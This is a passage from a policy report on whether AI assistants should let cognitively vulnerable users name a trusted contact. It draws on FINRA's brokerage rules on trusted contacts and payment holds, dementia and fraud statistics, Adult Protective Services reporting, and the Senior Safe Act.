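# Trusted contacts for AI assistants with cognitively vulnerable users

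## What a trusted contact is and whom it could help

A trusted contact is a person whom a company may alert if it fears that the customer or user who named them is at risk. US brokerages have had to ask their customers for one since 2018. OpenAI's ChatGPT has let users name one since May 2026, but only for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It is an open question whether AI assistants should offer this option to people whose memory or judgment is failing.

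In an invented case, a woman of 79 asks her assistant to help her move her savings to a "safe account". She explains that a man from her bank's fraud department rang to say that thieves had got into the old one. This is her third such request in a week, and each time she tells the story as if it were new. Banks don't ask customers to do this, so the caller is almost certainly a thief. The assistant can warn her and decline to help, but she may still go to the branch that afternoon and make the transfer herself. May the assistant tell anyone, and if so, should it tell her daughter, her bank or the police?

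A trusted contact is someone the user has chosen in advance, whom the company may alert. The contact gains no power over the user's account or decisions. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, a consultation that the body overseeing US brokerages opened in January 2026, states that naming people as trusted contacts does not give them power of attorney or make them a legal guardian, trustee or executor.

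Those other roles carry real authority. A power of attorney is a legal document that lets one person act for another, so a daughter who held one could move the savings herself. A guardian gets authority from a court, usually after the court finds that someone cannot manage alone, and may then decide against that person's wishes. A caregiver with account access can look into the service at any time, whereas a trusted contact sees nothing until an alert arrives. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease that gives a caregiver this kind of access. The caregiver controls the medication and allergy records the assistant relies on and can review a log of the changes it makes. Only four people have tried it, on simple tasks such as adding a calendar entry.

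A trusted contact is most like an emergency contact, and FINRA proposes to let brokerages use that name instead because commenters thought customers would find it more familiar. For an AI assistant, however, the two terms suggest different situations. A hospital calls an emergency contact when there is clearly a crisis, often because the patient cannot speak. With a trusted contact, a company may get in touch because it suspects a problem, while the user is at home, talking normally, and perhaps insisting that nothing is wrong.

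### Who is cognitively vulnerable

A cognitively vulnerable user is someone whose memory, attention or judgment is impaired enough, for any reason, to make ordinary decisions risky. The impairment can develop very differently depending on its cause, which matters because trusted contacts have to be named in advance.

Mild cognitive impairment is measurable cognitive decline beyond normal ageing that leaves people largely independent in everyday life. They can still manage their money and medicines but may need more time, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026). In dementia, the symptoms are severe enough to interfere with daily life. They usually worsen over years, but not steadily. People with Alzheimer's have good days, when their thinking can be much better, and bad days.

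Delirium is confusion that comes on within hours or days, often from an infection, an operation or a drug, and it often clears. A brain injury happens suddenly and may partly heal. Delirium and brain injury can both look like dementia. Intellectual disability begins in childhood, so there may be no decline to notice, and the Alzheimer's Association warns that in Down syndrome the existing disability can hide a new one. A person with mild impairment can still choose a contact, but a person can't choose one during delirium and needs to have done so beforehand.

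The University of Michigan's *One in 10 older Americans has dementia* reports on a nationally representative study that found dementia in nearly 10% of Americans over 65 and mild cognitive impairment in another 22%. With 65 million Americans now in that age group, those rates would mean roughly 6 million people with dementia and 14 million with mild impairment.

A newer survey gives lower figures. *Prevalence, risk factors, and racial disparities in probable and possible dementia* (Lee, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) used 2023 data on 7,574 people aged 65 and over who were living independently. It classed 7.8% as having probable dementia and 7.2% as having possible dementia. Among those aged 85 and over, 22.1% had probable dementia. Estimates for the milder category probably differ so widely mainly because researchers define it differently. Lee and colleagues classed people as having possible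 dementia only if they had no diagnosis and did badly in exactly one of three areas of thinking. The share of people with mild impairment is therefore much less certain than the share with dementia.

Many of these people have no diagnosis. In *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults*, Aliberti, Avelino‐Silva and colleagues (2026) tested large national samples from 2016. People who performed at the level of dementia and had trouble with daily tasks, but reported no diagnosis, made up 45.1% of dementia cases in the United States and 76.1% in Brazil. People who did not complain of memory trouble were more likely to be in this group. The Alzheimer's Association cites an estimate that only 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment get a diagnosis.

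The 45.1% figure needs a small correction because it relies on what people or their relatives told interviewers. *The Undoing of a Diagnosis* (Qian and Chen, 2025) compared such interviews with US insurance records and found that 41% of people with a recorded dementia diagnosis did not mention it when asked. Some of the people counted as undiagnosed have therefore probably been diagnosed. Either way, an assistant cannot rely on users to disclose a condition that they don't know about, have forgotten, or prefer to keep private.

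### Why money goes wrong early

Paying bills and weighing up an offer require general knowledge, memory for recent events and the ability to plan. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) note in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* that dementia damages these abilities in its earlier stages, and can also make people less conscientious and less inhibited. Unlike forgetting a word in conversation, forgetting a card payment costs money right away.

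Gresenz and colleagues matched credit files to Medicare records for nearly half a million people who later received a dementia diagnosis and about 2 million who never did. Missed payments were already more common seven years before the diagnosis, and credit scores were lower from six and a half years before. Problems appeared earlier with credit cards, which need month-to-month attention, than with mortgages. The effect is solid but modest. One year before diagnosis, the chance of a missed payment was 1.5 percentage points above its baseline, a rise of about a fifth, and most people who would later be diagnosed were still paying on time.

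British bank records support this. In *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared 50,226 bank customers with 16,742 similar customers whose attorneys eventually told the bank that the customers could no longer handle money. Small differences in spending appeared ten years before that notification, but what the researchers class as financial errors appeared only about two years before it. The declining group also reported slightly more fraud, with about 18 extra reports per 1,000 people over five years. The researchers think this is an underestimate because people with failing judgment are less likely to realise that someone has cheated them.

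Relatives often start to keep an eye on a person's accounts after a diagnosis, but until then the person acts alone. *Practical judgment in aging* suggests that exposure to fraud may peak in people who have begun to notice a decline in themselves, because they still make complicated decisions unsupervised while their judgment slips. This is so far a hypothesis. The group scored as somewhat more susceptible to scams, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the hypothesis is right, the people most exposed to fraud are also those a trusted contact fits best, because they run their own affairs and would have good reason to resent a guardian.

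### How much money, and how many users

FINRA puts fraud losses among Americans over 60 at more than $4.8 billion for 2024. In 2025, people aged 60 and over reported $7.75 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, up 59% from the year before, according to the trade outlet HousingWire. They filed 201,266 complaints, with an average loss of $38,500, and more than 12,400 of them lost over $100,000 each. They lost $3.52 billion to investment fraud, $1.04 billion to fake technical and customer support, and $584 million to romance and similar confidence scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists losses of $20.877 billion across all ages.

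These totals cover only what victims report and group victims by age, so they don't show how much of the loss fell on people with cognitive impairment, or how much of the rise came from more fraud and how much from more reporting. A survey that asks the same question each time is a useful check on the rise. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that 5.0% of participants in a long-running US study of middle-aged and older people reported being a victim of fraud in the previous five years when asked in 2008, and 10.2% in 2022. The question was vague enough that some participants may have counted failed attempts, but its wording is unlikely to explain the doubling because it stayed the same.

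Older people are also starting to use AI assistants. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 19% of Americans aged 65 and over said in February 2026 that they used ChatGPT, compared with 10% in 2025 and 4% in 2023. Pew changed its question in 2026, which may explain part of the latest increase. Among people aged 50 to 64, the 2026 share was 37%.

Nineteen percent of 65 million is about 12 million people. If dementia were as common among them as among others their age, more than a million would have it. That estimate is surely too high, because dementia makes any new technology harder to take up. Mild impairment is a smaller obstacle, and today's users will get older.

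Some people with impairments already use AI assistants. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents accounts of 45 people with a clinical diagnosis, 22 of them mildly impaired, who used generative AI tools or had them in their care. About half had used assistants that answer medical questions, and 12 had used conversational companions, mostly people who were mildly impaired or lived alone. The researchers recruited people who had recently used such technology, so the study doesn't show how common such use is. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* reports that 66% of Americans aged 50 and over are interested in AI for fraud detection and financial planning, but only 38% are interested in AI for emotional support. Someone interested in a tool that detects fraud may still not want it to contact a relative.

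### The parts of the mechanism

Five things have to happen before a trusted contact can help the woman with the "safe account".

1. She names a contact. She has to do it while she still has capacity, meaning the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time, and the person she picks has to be willing.
2. The assistant, or software that monitors it, notices a problem. If the service keeps no record from one conversation to the next, her third request looks exactly like her first.
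3. The company decides whether to alert. It has to settle how sure it must be, whether an employee looks at the case, and whether to speak to her before speaking to anyone else.
4. The company tells the contact. The alert can be as thin as a request to check on her, or it can include the caller's story. More detail lets her daughter act faster and gives away more of a private conversation.
5. The contact does something, or fails to. Her daughter can phone, drive over, or persuade her to ring the bank on its published number. She cannot cancel the transfer, because the alert gives her no authority. If she is on a long flight, the alert achieves nothing, and if she is in league with the caller it does harm.

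Alerting the contact is one form of escalation, which means taking a concern outside the conversation to another person or organization. Calling the police or a bank would be another.

### A failing mind or a dangerous event

FINRA expects brokerages to turn to trusted contacts both when a customer's capacity may be diminished and when someone may be exploiting the customer. The woman's request to send her savings where a stranger told her to is dangerous and may be a sign of exploitation. Her telling the story afresh each time may be a sign of diminished capacity, since the Alzheimer's Association lists asking the same questions over and over among the common early signs of the disease.

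The assistant can recognise the scam without knowing anything about her brain, because the evidence is in the request itself. The "safe account" story is a fraud whoever hears it, and a healthy man of 40 could also lose his savings to it. There may be only hours in which to act.

Decline has no such moment, so the assistant has to infer it from weak signs that have other explanations. The caller may have rung three times and coached her to start again, or she may have slept badly. The inference is also a guess about her health. It can usually wait for a second look, although sudden confusion may be delirium and need a doctor the same day.

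A mistake about the transfer would also lead only to an awkward phone call from her daughter, whereas her family may treat her differently for years if the company is wrong about her mind. Meng and colleagues found that protective features which helped severely impaired users could restrict mildly impaired ones. Mildly impaired users are also the best placed to name a contact.

Yet the two triggers are hard to separate completely. If she cannot remember on Friday that the assistant warned her on Tuesday, another warning is unlikely to protect her, so the case for alerting someone about the transfer is stronger. The company could still limit the alert to the transfer and not mention her memory. She might well agree to that in advance but refuse to let the company tell her daughter what it thinks of her mental abilities.

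## How US brokerages use trusted contacts

US brokerages must give customers a written notice that treats naming a trusted contact as agreement that the firm may call that person about both possible exploitation and the customer's health. A woman who wants the firm to tell her daughter about a dangerous transfer, but not about her memory, can't easily limit her consent that way.

The rules behind that notice come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA (2026) describes itself as a not-for-profit organization that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms and examines the firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of the securities markets, oversees FINRA. At least 1,135 of FINRA's member firms served ordinary investors at the end of 2024. FINRA does not regulate banks, so its rules would protect the woman's investment account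 but not her checking account.

Two of these rules took effect in February 2018 and work together. Rule 4512 covers whom a firm may call, and Rule 2165 lets the firm pause a payment while it investigates a suspicion.

### Naming a contact

Under Rule 4512, a firm must make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact when it opens an account for anyone other than an institution, and again when it updates the account's records. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*, which introduced both rules in 2017, explains that asking the customer, even just on the application form, is ordinarily enough. A customer who declines or ignores the question can still open the account.

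The firm must also tell the customer in writing when it may call the contact. Even customers who name nobody must get this notice, partly because it may help them decide. It has to list what the firm may discuss:

- possible financial exploitation
- the customer's current contact details
- the customer's health status
- who, if anyone, is the customer's legal guardian, executor, trustee or holder of a power of attorney
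- anything else that Rule 2165 allows, such as the news that the firm has paused a payment.

So a firm might call because a customer has stopped answering letters, or because it suspects Alzheimer's disease.

The contact must be at least 18, but FINRA does not expect firms to check. Almost any adult qualifies, including a joint account holder or someone who already has a power of attorney, but being a trusted contact gives them no extra authority. The firm does not have to tell contacts that a customer has named them, so a contact might first learn of it when the firm calls about a problem. The firm can also decide how much to believe what the contact says. If a customer asks to replace a close relative with a stranger, FINRA advises firms to treat the request as a possible sign of exploitation.

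No part of Rule 4512 depends on the firm holding the customer's money, so an AI company could copy this half of the system almost unchanged.

### Pausing a payment

Suppose the 79-year-old woman asks her brokerage to wire her savings to the "safe account". Rule 2165 lets the firm place a temporary hold, which pauses the payment for a limited time, if she is a "specified adult" under the rule and the firm reasonably believes that someone has exploited her, is exploiting her, has tried to, or will try to.

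She is a specified adult because she is at least 65. A younger adult qualifies only if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves that person unable to protect their own interests. The impairment can be temporary, such as an illness. Staff may rely on what they have noticed when dealing with the customer, but they can't ignore contrary evidence, such as a court order. Because of the age test, the firm doesn't have to judge whether an older customer is mentally impaired, which is the judgment an AI company would find hardest to make.

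Financial exploitation here covers wrongfully taking or using a specified adult's money or securities, as well as gaining control of their property through deception, intimidation or undue influence, including through a power of attorney. The definition includes the caller with the "safe account" story, and would also include a son who used his legal authority to empty the account.

"Reasonable belief" is vaguer, because FINRA gives firms no checklist. NASAA (2026), the association of state and other North American securities regulators, has asked FINRA to publish examples of facts that would be enough to support a reasonable belief. NASAA argues that without these examples, one firm may act on the size of a transaction and another on how unusual it looks, so customers in the same position will get different treatment.

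The broker who takes the woman's call cannot place the hold alone. Someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role listed by job title in the firm's written procedures must make that decision. One reason for caution is that a firm could misuse a hold to keep a customer from moving to a competitor. FINRA has warned that it would discipline any firm that did.

A hold applies only to the suspicious payment or trade, so the firm must still let the customer's regular bill payments go through. At first, firms could pause only transfers of money or securities out of an account. FINRA later let them pause trades too, because selling an investment can lead to taxes and charges even if the money stays in the account.

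The firm must start an internal review as soon as it places the hold. Within two business days, it must tell the customer, everyone else with authority over the account, and the trusted contact why it placed the hold. An email or a voicemail is enough. The firm can leave out a contact it cannot reach or reasonably believes to be involved in the exploitation. It can also delay notifying the contact while it investigates a suspicion about them, but it should send the notice if the suspicion proves wrong.

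If the firm doesn't place a hold, it has no duty to call the contact. FINRA encourages firms to try to resolve the matter with the customer first, unless that would expose the customer to further harm. So if an employee persuades the woman not to send the wire, her daughter may never hear about it.

A hold can last 15 business days, or three weeks, based on the firm's reasonable belief. The firm can add 10 business days if its internal review supports that belief, and another 30 if it has reported the case to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or 11 weeks. A state agency can request a longer hold, including by phone.

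Firms don't have to use holds. Rule 2165 is a safe harbor, which means it protects firms that meet its conditions from liability under specific rules. In this case, those are three FINRA rules on honorable conduct, misuse of customers' assets and account transfers. Before 2018, some firms worried that holding a customer's money would itself break FINRA's rules.

An AI company that only talks to the woman can't place a hold on her savings. When the brokerage calls her daughter after placing a hold, the money is still in the account, and she and her daughter may have weeks to talk. If the AI company called, her daughter would have to act before the transfer went through.

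### Why the privacy rule allows the call

Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule for brokerages, restricts what a firm can tell outsiders about a customer. When the SEC approved the trusted contact rules in 2017, it confirmed that calls to a contact would comply with Regulation S-P because firms would be sharing information with the customer's consent, to protect against fraud or unauthorized transactions, or to comply with laws and rules.

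These grounds do not support every call equally. All of them can justify a notice about a hold, because the firm suspects exploitation and Rule 2165 requires it to tell the contact. A call about suspected dementia, with no sign of fraud, seems to be justified almost entirely by consent, because no rule requires the call and there is no suspected theft to stop.

The quality of the consent therefore matters. FINRA wants firms to write the notice so that customers understand that naming someone means consenting to these calls. But NASAA points out that FINRA's oversight reports for 2025 and 2026 both describe firms that asked for a contact without explaining in writing when they might call that person.

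Declining to name a trusted contact doesn't guarantee privacy. Some firms' account agreements let them call a relative, or a person "reasonably associated" with the customer, if they suspect exploitation and have no contact on file. Naming a contact therefore gives customers some say in who hears about their affairs.

### How many customers name someone

In a 2024 survey by FINRA's investor education foundation, 42% of investors said they had authorized a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. FINRA reports that 81% of those without a contact did not recall anyone asking them to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to.

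The willing group makes up about 26% of all investors. If all of them named a contact, the share of investors with one would rise to about 68%. Real uptake would be lower, since saying yes to an interviewer takes less effort than choosing a person and filling in a form.

Some of the 81% probably passed over the question years ago among the other boxes on an application, and a firm does not have to ask a customer whose account predates the rule until it next updates the customer's records. The figure therefore does not prove that firms failed to ask, but some did fail. FINRA's examiners found firms that made no reasonable attempt to get a contact, and NASAA mentions one that left the question out of the letter it sends customers every 36 months to update their records.

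PIABA (2026), a bar association for lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokerages, blames weak enforcement for the slow growth in trusted contacts. By its count, FINRA has never brought a public case against a firm for failing to make reasonable efforts to get or use them. An AI company that made the option hard to find in its settings could expect similarly slow growth. The survey covers investors of all ages, so it does not show how many people with failing memory have named a trusted contact.

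### Evidence that contacts and holds prevent losses

There is little evidence on how well these protections work, and it concerns temporary holds more than trusted contacts. FINRA reviewed its protections for older investors in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that temporary holds had played a "critical role". It cited favorable comments from firms and others, and four cases from its telephone helpline for older investors. In the largest, a hold stopped a customer from losing $200,000, about two-thirds of the account, to a scam involving a supposed CIA lawsuit. In the other three, holds prevented losses of $60,000 to a romance scam, $50,000 to a brother-in-law and $10,000 to a lottery scam.

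These four cases show that a hold can work, but FINRA picked them as successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often holds work or how often they stop a payment the customer was entitled to make. FINRA doesn't credit a call to a trusted contact in any of the four.

FINRA also surveyed all its member firms in early 2020, and 238 of about 3,500 replied. Among firms that had placed holds, about 53% had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, the limit at the time. When cases took longer than that, 35% of firms said they took 26 to 50 days on average, and 59% said 51 to 100 days. The most common reason for the delay was that a state agency or court was still considering the case. Other common reasons were that the customer did not answer the firm's questions or did not believe that anyone was exploiting them.

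The survey counted firms, not cases, so a firm with one slow case in fifty could give the same answer as a firm whose cases were all slow. FINRA still relied on these figures in its January 2026 notice. It predicted that more trusted contacts would help firms prevent losses but did not estimate how much. It also said it could not gauge the indirect costs of longer holds, such as missed investments and customers leaving.

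There is better evidence for making people pause. FINRA cites an experiment by Kircanski and colleagues in which people put into a state of strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, reported more interest in buying falsely advertised goods. It also cites a survey by DeLiema, Li and Mottola of 1,375 people who had reported a scam. Those who already knew about such frauds were less likely to lose money in nearly every type of scam. The findings suggest that a firm should slow the customer down and explain the trick, but neither study tested calling a relative.

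PIABA says that firms can often stop a scam by quickly calling the trusted contact, but that too many collect the name and never use it. Its members see how these cases unfold, but they mostly meet clients whose firms did not stop the loss, so they can't easily tell how often a call would have succeeded.

Loss totals are little help in measuring the effect of trusted contacts because they cover only what victims report. PIABA cites the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which counted $2.4 billion in fraud losses reported by older adults in 2024 but estimated that the true figure could be as high as $81.5 billion. With that much uncertainty, even a large benefit from trusted contacts could go undetected.

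Firms' own files would be more useful. Rule 2165 requires firms to record each suspicious request that leads to a hold, the reasons for the hold, whom they notified and what their review found. FINRA could use those records to compare cases where a contact answered with similar cases where nobody did. Neither its 2020 review nor its 2026 notice makes that comparison. An AI company could plan for such a comparison before launching a trusted contact feature.

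### The 2026 proposals

FINRA's board approved changes in December 2025 (FINRA, 2025). FINRA put them out for comment in January 2026 and filed a revised version with the SEC on August 13.

The changes to trusted contacts are small. They would allow the name "emergency contact". They would also let a customer choose one person for all present and future accounts at a firm, because some customers have named a contact on one account and overlooked the others.

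The maximum hold under Rule 2165 would rise from 55 business days to 145, or 29 weeks. A firm could extend a hold three more times, by 30 business days each time. For each extension, it would need to have followed up with the authority it had reported to, received no substantive answer (an automatic acknowledgment would not count), and still believe that someone was exploiting the customer. The firm would have to notify the customer and the trusted contact again at the first extension past day 55. It could report to federal as well as state authorities, and could let specialists in fraud or the protection of older investors place holds.

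FINRA wants the extra time because investigations are slow. Many cases go to Adult Protective Services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse, neglect and exploitation of vulnerable adults. Their national association told FINRA that investigations of all kinds take about 55 business days on average. Financial cases are often the most complex, and some stay open for more than a year, so even 145 days would be too short for the slowest ones.

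The bigger change is Rule 2166, which FINRA calls a "speed bump". It would let a firm briefly delay a payment or trade for any adult customer if it reasonably believed that a third party was deceiving the customer. Rule 2165 doesn't protect a healthy man of 40 who falls for the "safe account" story, but Rule 2166 would. The firm would use the delay to explain the scam to him away from the caller's influence and try to change his mind.

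The January version allowed a delay of five business days and required the firm to notify the trusted contact within two. The August filing doubled the delay to ten. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that firms and advocacy groups had pressed for more time. According to the filing, ten days would give firms a better chance to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange to meet in person, although it would also tie up the customer's money for longer.

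The SEC had not approved any of this by November 20, 2026. Comments were due by September 30, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026), and the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists no order on the filing among its releases from September 18 to November 20. The SEC normally has 45 days to act after it publishes a filing, and can extend that to 90. If it gave the usual three weeks for comments, the 90 days would end in early December. Until it acts, the limit remains 55 business days and Rule 2166 is only a proposal.

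### What the commenters disagreed about

Four groups set out most of the disagreement in their responses to the January notice: NASAA, PIABA, SIFMA (2026) and the American Securities Association. SIFMA is the main trade association for US brokerages, investment banks and asset managers. The American Securities Association is a trade group that asked for rules smaller and regional firms could manage.

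PIABA's main complaint is that firms don't have to place holds. It argues that a firm should have to act when it believes a thief is about to take a customer's savings, because many of the worst scams are run from abroad and money that has left the brokerage often can't be recovered. PIABA adds that most states already require brokerages to report suspected exploitation. SIFMA wants holds to stay optional and asked FINRA to make clear that firms could rely on their own contracts instead of the new safe harbor. FINRA kept the speed bump optional.

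PIABA is persuasive about cases where the firm believes a theft is under way. But a duty would also affect doubtful cases, because firms afraid of punishment for missing a fraud would probably stop more legitimate payments. PIABA's own members have seen firms freeze accounts for more than 55 days on unreasonable suspicions. PIABA partly addresses this problem by allowing "other reasonable responses" in place of a hold, which could include calling the trusted contact.

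NASAA is more concerned that firms will call the wrong person. It wants them to confirm they are speaking to the contact the customer chose before revealing anything. It also wants them to check at least once a year that the customer still wants that contact, and to consider asking for a second contact in case the first is unreachable or compromised. PIABA also favors a yearly review, since a divorce or a death can make an old choice useless or harmful. These checks would matter at least as much to an AI company, which may know only the contact's name and phone number.

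The groups also disagree about the new label, "emergency contact." SIFMA expects it to persuade more customers to name someone. NASAA replies that customers may think only of medical emergencies, and might choose someone else if they knew the person would hear about their money. PIABA does not mind which term firms use as long as they explain it. No one presented a test of whether the new label changes how many customers name a contact or whom they choose.

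SIFMA supports a limit of 145 business days on holds because the investigating agencies are short of staff. PIABA calls that "way too long" and would keep the limit at 55, since older customers need their money to live on and have little power to hurry an investigation. NASAA asked FINRA for data to justify the increase and recalled comments from 2015 about older people who could not pay their bills, or who split or stopped their medication, when firms delayed their money. According to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026), the association thought 145 days excessive in many cases and suggested partial holds or closer monitoring instead.

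They also disagreed about how long the speed bump should last. PIABA thought five business days was enough and ten was too many. The American Securities Association accepted five, with one or two short extensions if law enforcement asked for them. SIFMA wanted at least ten and argued that 60 would suit some cases best, because banks can have 60 days to recall certain electronic payments. A short delay is easier to justify, since a customer who is right about a payment loses little by waiting a week. FINRA needs the data NASAA requested before it can justify a six-month hold.

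The dispute over when and how firms should notify trusted contacts is the most relevant one for AI assistants. SIFMA objects to a rule that would make firms tell the trusted contact about every delay for suspected fraud, even when nothing suggests that the customer is vulnerable. It says firms resolve many of these cases just by warning the customer. Customers may find a call to a relative intrusive, and fewer may then agree to name a contact. NASAA wants firms to send a message each time they extend a long hold, give enough detail to explain the suspicion, and provide a staff member whom the customer and the contact can easily reach. PIABA wants the notices in writing.

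SIFMA has no figures showing that notices discourage customers from naming or keeping a contact, and its members would save money by sending fewer. But its argument is plausible because naming a contact is voluntary. A woman whose daughter hears about every odd payment can remove her daughter's name. That is a reason to speak to the user first and call the contact only when a warning has failed or seems unlikely to work. The NASAA proposals mostly concern what should happen after that point, so a company could adopt them as well.

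### Impairment without exploitation

SIFMA and the American Securities Association also asked how a firm could turn a speed bump into a longer hold. A firm might delay a payment because it looks like fraud and then discover that the customer is impaired. Both groups wanted FINRA to confirm that the firm could then switch to Rule 2165.

That would not help an impaired customer whom nobody is exploiting. Suppose a man of 72 with early dementia sells a sensible mix of investments to put everything into one company, which he has confused with another. He could lose as much as he would to a thief. But nobody has deceived him or taken anything from him, so neither Rule 2165 nor the proposed Rule 2166 would protect a firm that paused the trade.

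Some commenters wanted FINRA to extend holds to such cases, and others opposed it. FINRA decided it had received too little comment to settle the question, and the August proposals leave it open. FINRA's rules let a firm call the man's trusted contact about his health but give it no safe harbor for stopping the trade, though the firm's own account agreement may give it other options. If he has not named a trusted contact, the firm may not be able to call anyone about his health.

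## Elder financial exploitation law and AI companies

A brokerage that suspects someone is stealing from an older customer can call the trusted contact and also report the case to the authorities. Most states require it to report. Legislators wrote these reporting laws mainly for financial firms and for professions such as medicine and social work. The laws mostly don't cover a company that runs an AI assistant, although they may cover its employees.

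### Who must report

Every state has an Adult Protective Services program, and anyone may report to it. Fourteen states require everyone to report suspected abuse, neglect or exploitation, according to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, which has the latest national figures. Other states require only particular professions to report.

A universal duty to report could apply to people who work for an AI company. Chapter 48 of the Texas Human Resources Code applies to any person who has cause to believe that someone is exploiting an older adult, and an employee who reads a flagged conversation may well have cause. It is much less clear whether the company has "cause to believe" anything when only software has processed the conversation, or whether the Texas duty binds a reviewer who works in another state. Having employees check alerts should reduce mistakes,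 but it may also create a duty to report that would not arise with a fully automated system.

Even then, it matters who is taking the money. Texas defines exploitation as an act by a caretaker, a relative or another person with an ongoing relationship to the victim. A son who empties his mother's account fits that definition, but a stranger who phones and tells her to move her money to a "safe account" probably doesn't. The Administration for Community Living notes that some agencies leave certain phone scams to the police and other authorities.

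States also differ in whom they protect. Thirty-five programs serve adults of any age, but only if they have a disability, which some states call dependency or vulnerability. Another 13, including those in California and Texas, also accept older people who have no disability. A 79-year-old woman with no known impairment therefore qualifies in California but may not in Florida. An AI company would need to know where she lives to tell whether an agency would take her case. New federal rules set some national standards for these programs, but states have until May 2028 to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026).

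Almost all agencies also investigate self-neglect, which FINRA's temporary holds don't cover. Self-neglect includes being unable to manage one's own finances because of an impairment. The 72-year-old man who puts his savings into the wrong company could qualify, although nobody has cheated him.

### What happens to a report

A hotline worker records the identities of the victim and suspected abuser, the location and the type of harm, then decides whether the case meets the state's criteria. In the fiscal year ending September 2023, agencies received 1,531,766 reports and accepted 57.8% of them.

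An investigator then contacts the person, assesses their needs and gathers evidence, sometimes from relatives or the police. About 61% of investigations start within a day. The median investigation takes 36 days, though FINRA notes that financial cases can last more than a year. Even an investigation that started a day later would be too late for a woman who plans to go to the bank this afternoon.

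At the end of an investigation, the agency decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, the agency calls the allegation "substantiated" and counts the person as a victim. Victims can still refuse help unless a court has found them unable to make sound decisions about their health and safety. In 2023, agencies counted 303,338 victims, or 34.6% of the people whose cases they investigated. Of those victims, 45.6% received services.

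Financial cases are harder to prove. Agencies substantiated 15.2% of allegations of financial exploitation, compared with 45.7% for self-neglect. If agencies accept financial reports at about the same rate as others, they substantiate roughly nine in every 100 they receive. Many of the rest may still be true, because an agency can fail to find enough evidence. Professionals were a source of more than half of all the investigations, so an AI company that knows a user only through text should not expect its reports to be substantiated more often.

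The odds that a report is investigated and substantiated also depend on the state. Virginia investigated 64% of its reports in 2024 and substantiated 44% of those, according to *Adult Protective Services 2024 At a Glance* (2025) from DARS, the state department that oversees the program. Michigan's agency turned away 63% of referrals in fiscal 2024 and substantiated 41% of the cases it investigated, according to Michigan News Source. The broadcaster FOX 13 found that Utah's substantiation rate was about a sixth of the national average, which advocates there blamed on understaffing and heavy caseloads. Differences in legal definitions must explain some of these gaps, so a low rate doesn't prove that a state investigates badly.

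Agencies have little capacity for more work. They have about 9,000 full-time hotline workers and investigators, or roughly one for every 100 people investigated in a year. The Congressional Research Service puts total spending in 2022 at $480 million, or about $560 per person investigated. The Arizona Department of Economic Security has relayed a warning that overloaded investigators may skip home visits and close cases too early.

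AI companies could add a lot to that load. If about 12 million older Americans use ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported 1% of them each year, agencies would receive 120,000 more reports annually, an 8% increase from one company. A trusted contact can screen cases first. For example, a daughter who gets an alert can find out what happened and then report it herself, including her mother's address and what the caller told her mother.

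### The Senior Safe Act

Financial firms used to worry that they would be sued for reporting suspected exploitation of a customer to the government. In 2018, when the Senior Safe Act was new, AARP wrote that fear of breaking privacy rules had often made firms reluctant to report. It cited a survey in which 56% of investment advisers who had seen or suspected exploitation had not reported it.

The act, titled *Immunity from suit for disclosure of financial exploitation of senior citizens* in the U.S. Code, protects people at financial firms who tell a government agency or a body such as FINRA that they suspect someone is exploiting a person aged 65 or over. Covered agencies include financial regulators, the police and Adult Protective Services. The act protects supervisors, compliance and legal staff, brokers, investment advisers' representatives and people who sell insurance, provided they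 report in good faith and with reasonable care.

They must also have had training in how to spot exploitation, how to report it and why customers' privacy matters. For the firm itself to be immune, it must have trained everyone on a longer list before the report was made, including employees who regularly meet older customers or approve their transactions. A bank that trained its compliance officer but not its tellers could therefore be sued over the officer's report, even though she is immune.

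The act applies to banks, credit unions, investment advisers, brokerages, insurance companies and agencies, and transfer agents, which keep records of who owns a company's or fund's shares. It doesn't cover an AI company unless the company also runs one of those businesses. If a bank puts an AI assistant in its app and a trained compliance officer reports what a customer typed, the bank can still be immune, but the company that supplied the model isn't.

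Even if AI companies were added to the list, the act would not cover them when they alert a trusted contact, because it covers only reports to official bodies. It doesn't cover a bank that calls a customer's daughter either.

An AI company that reports to Adult Protective Services may have some protection under state law. Texas, for instance, gives immunity to anyone who reports in good faith, but this immunity covers a report to the state, not a call to a relative.

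### NASAA's model act

The closest precedent for protecting a company that sends an alert is a model act that NASAA, the association of securities regulators, published in 2016 for states to adopt or adapt. If staff at a brokerage or investment adviser reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer, they must promptly notify both Adult Protective Services and the state securities regulator. They may also notify a third party whom the customer named earlier, unless they suspect that person of the exploitation. The firm may delay a payment. The model act gives staff and firms immunity for these steps if they act in good faith and with reasonable care.

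PIABA describes the model act as the foundation for much of the state legislation on reporting and delayed payments. So legislators have already had to consider whether a firm should be protected from lawsuits when it warns a person the customer chose. The protection covers only securities firms, so an AI company can't use it.

### The 2026 bill on mutual funds

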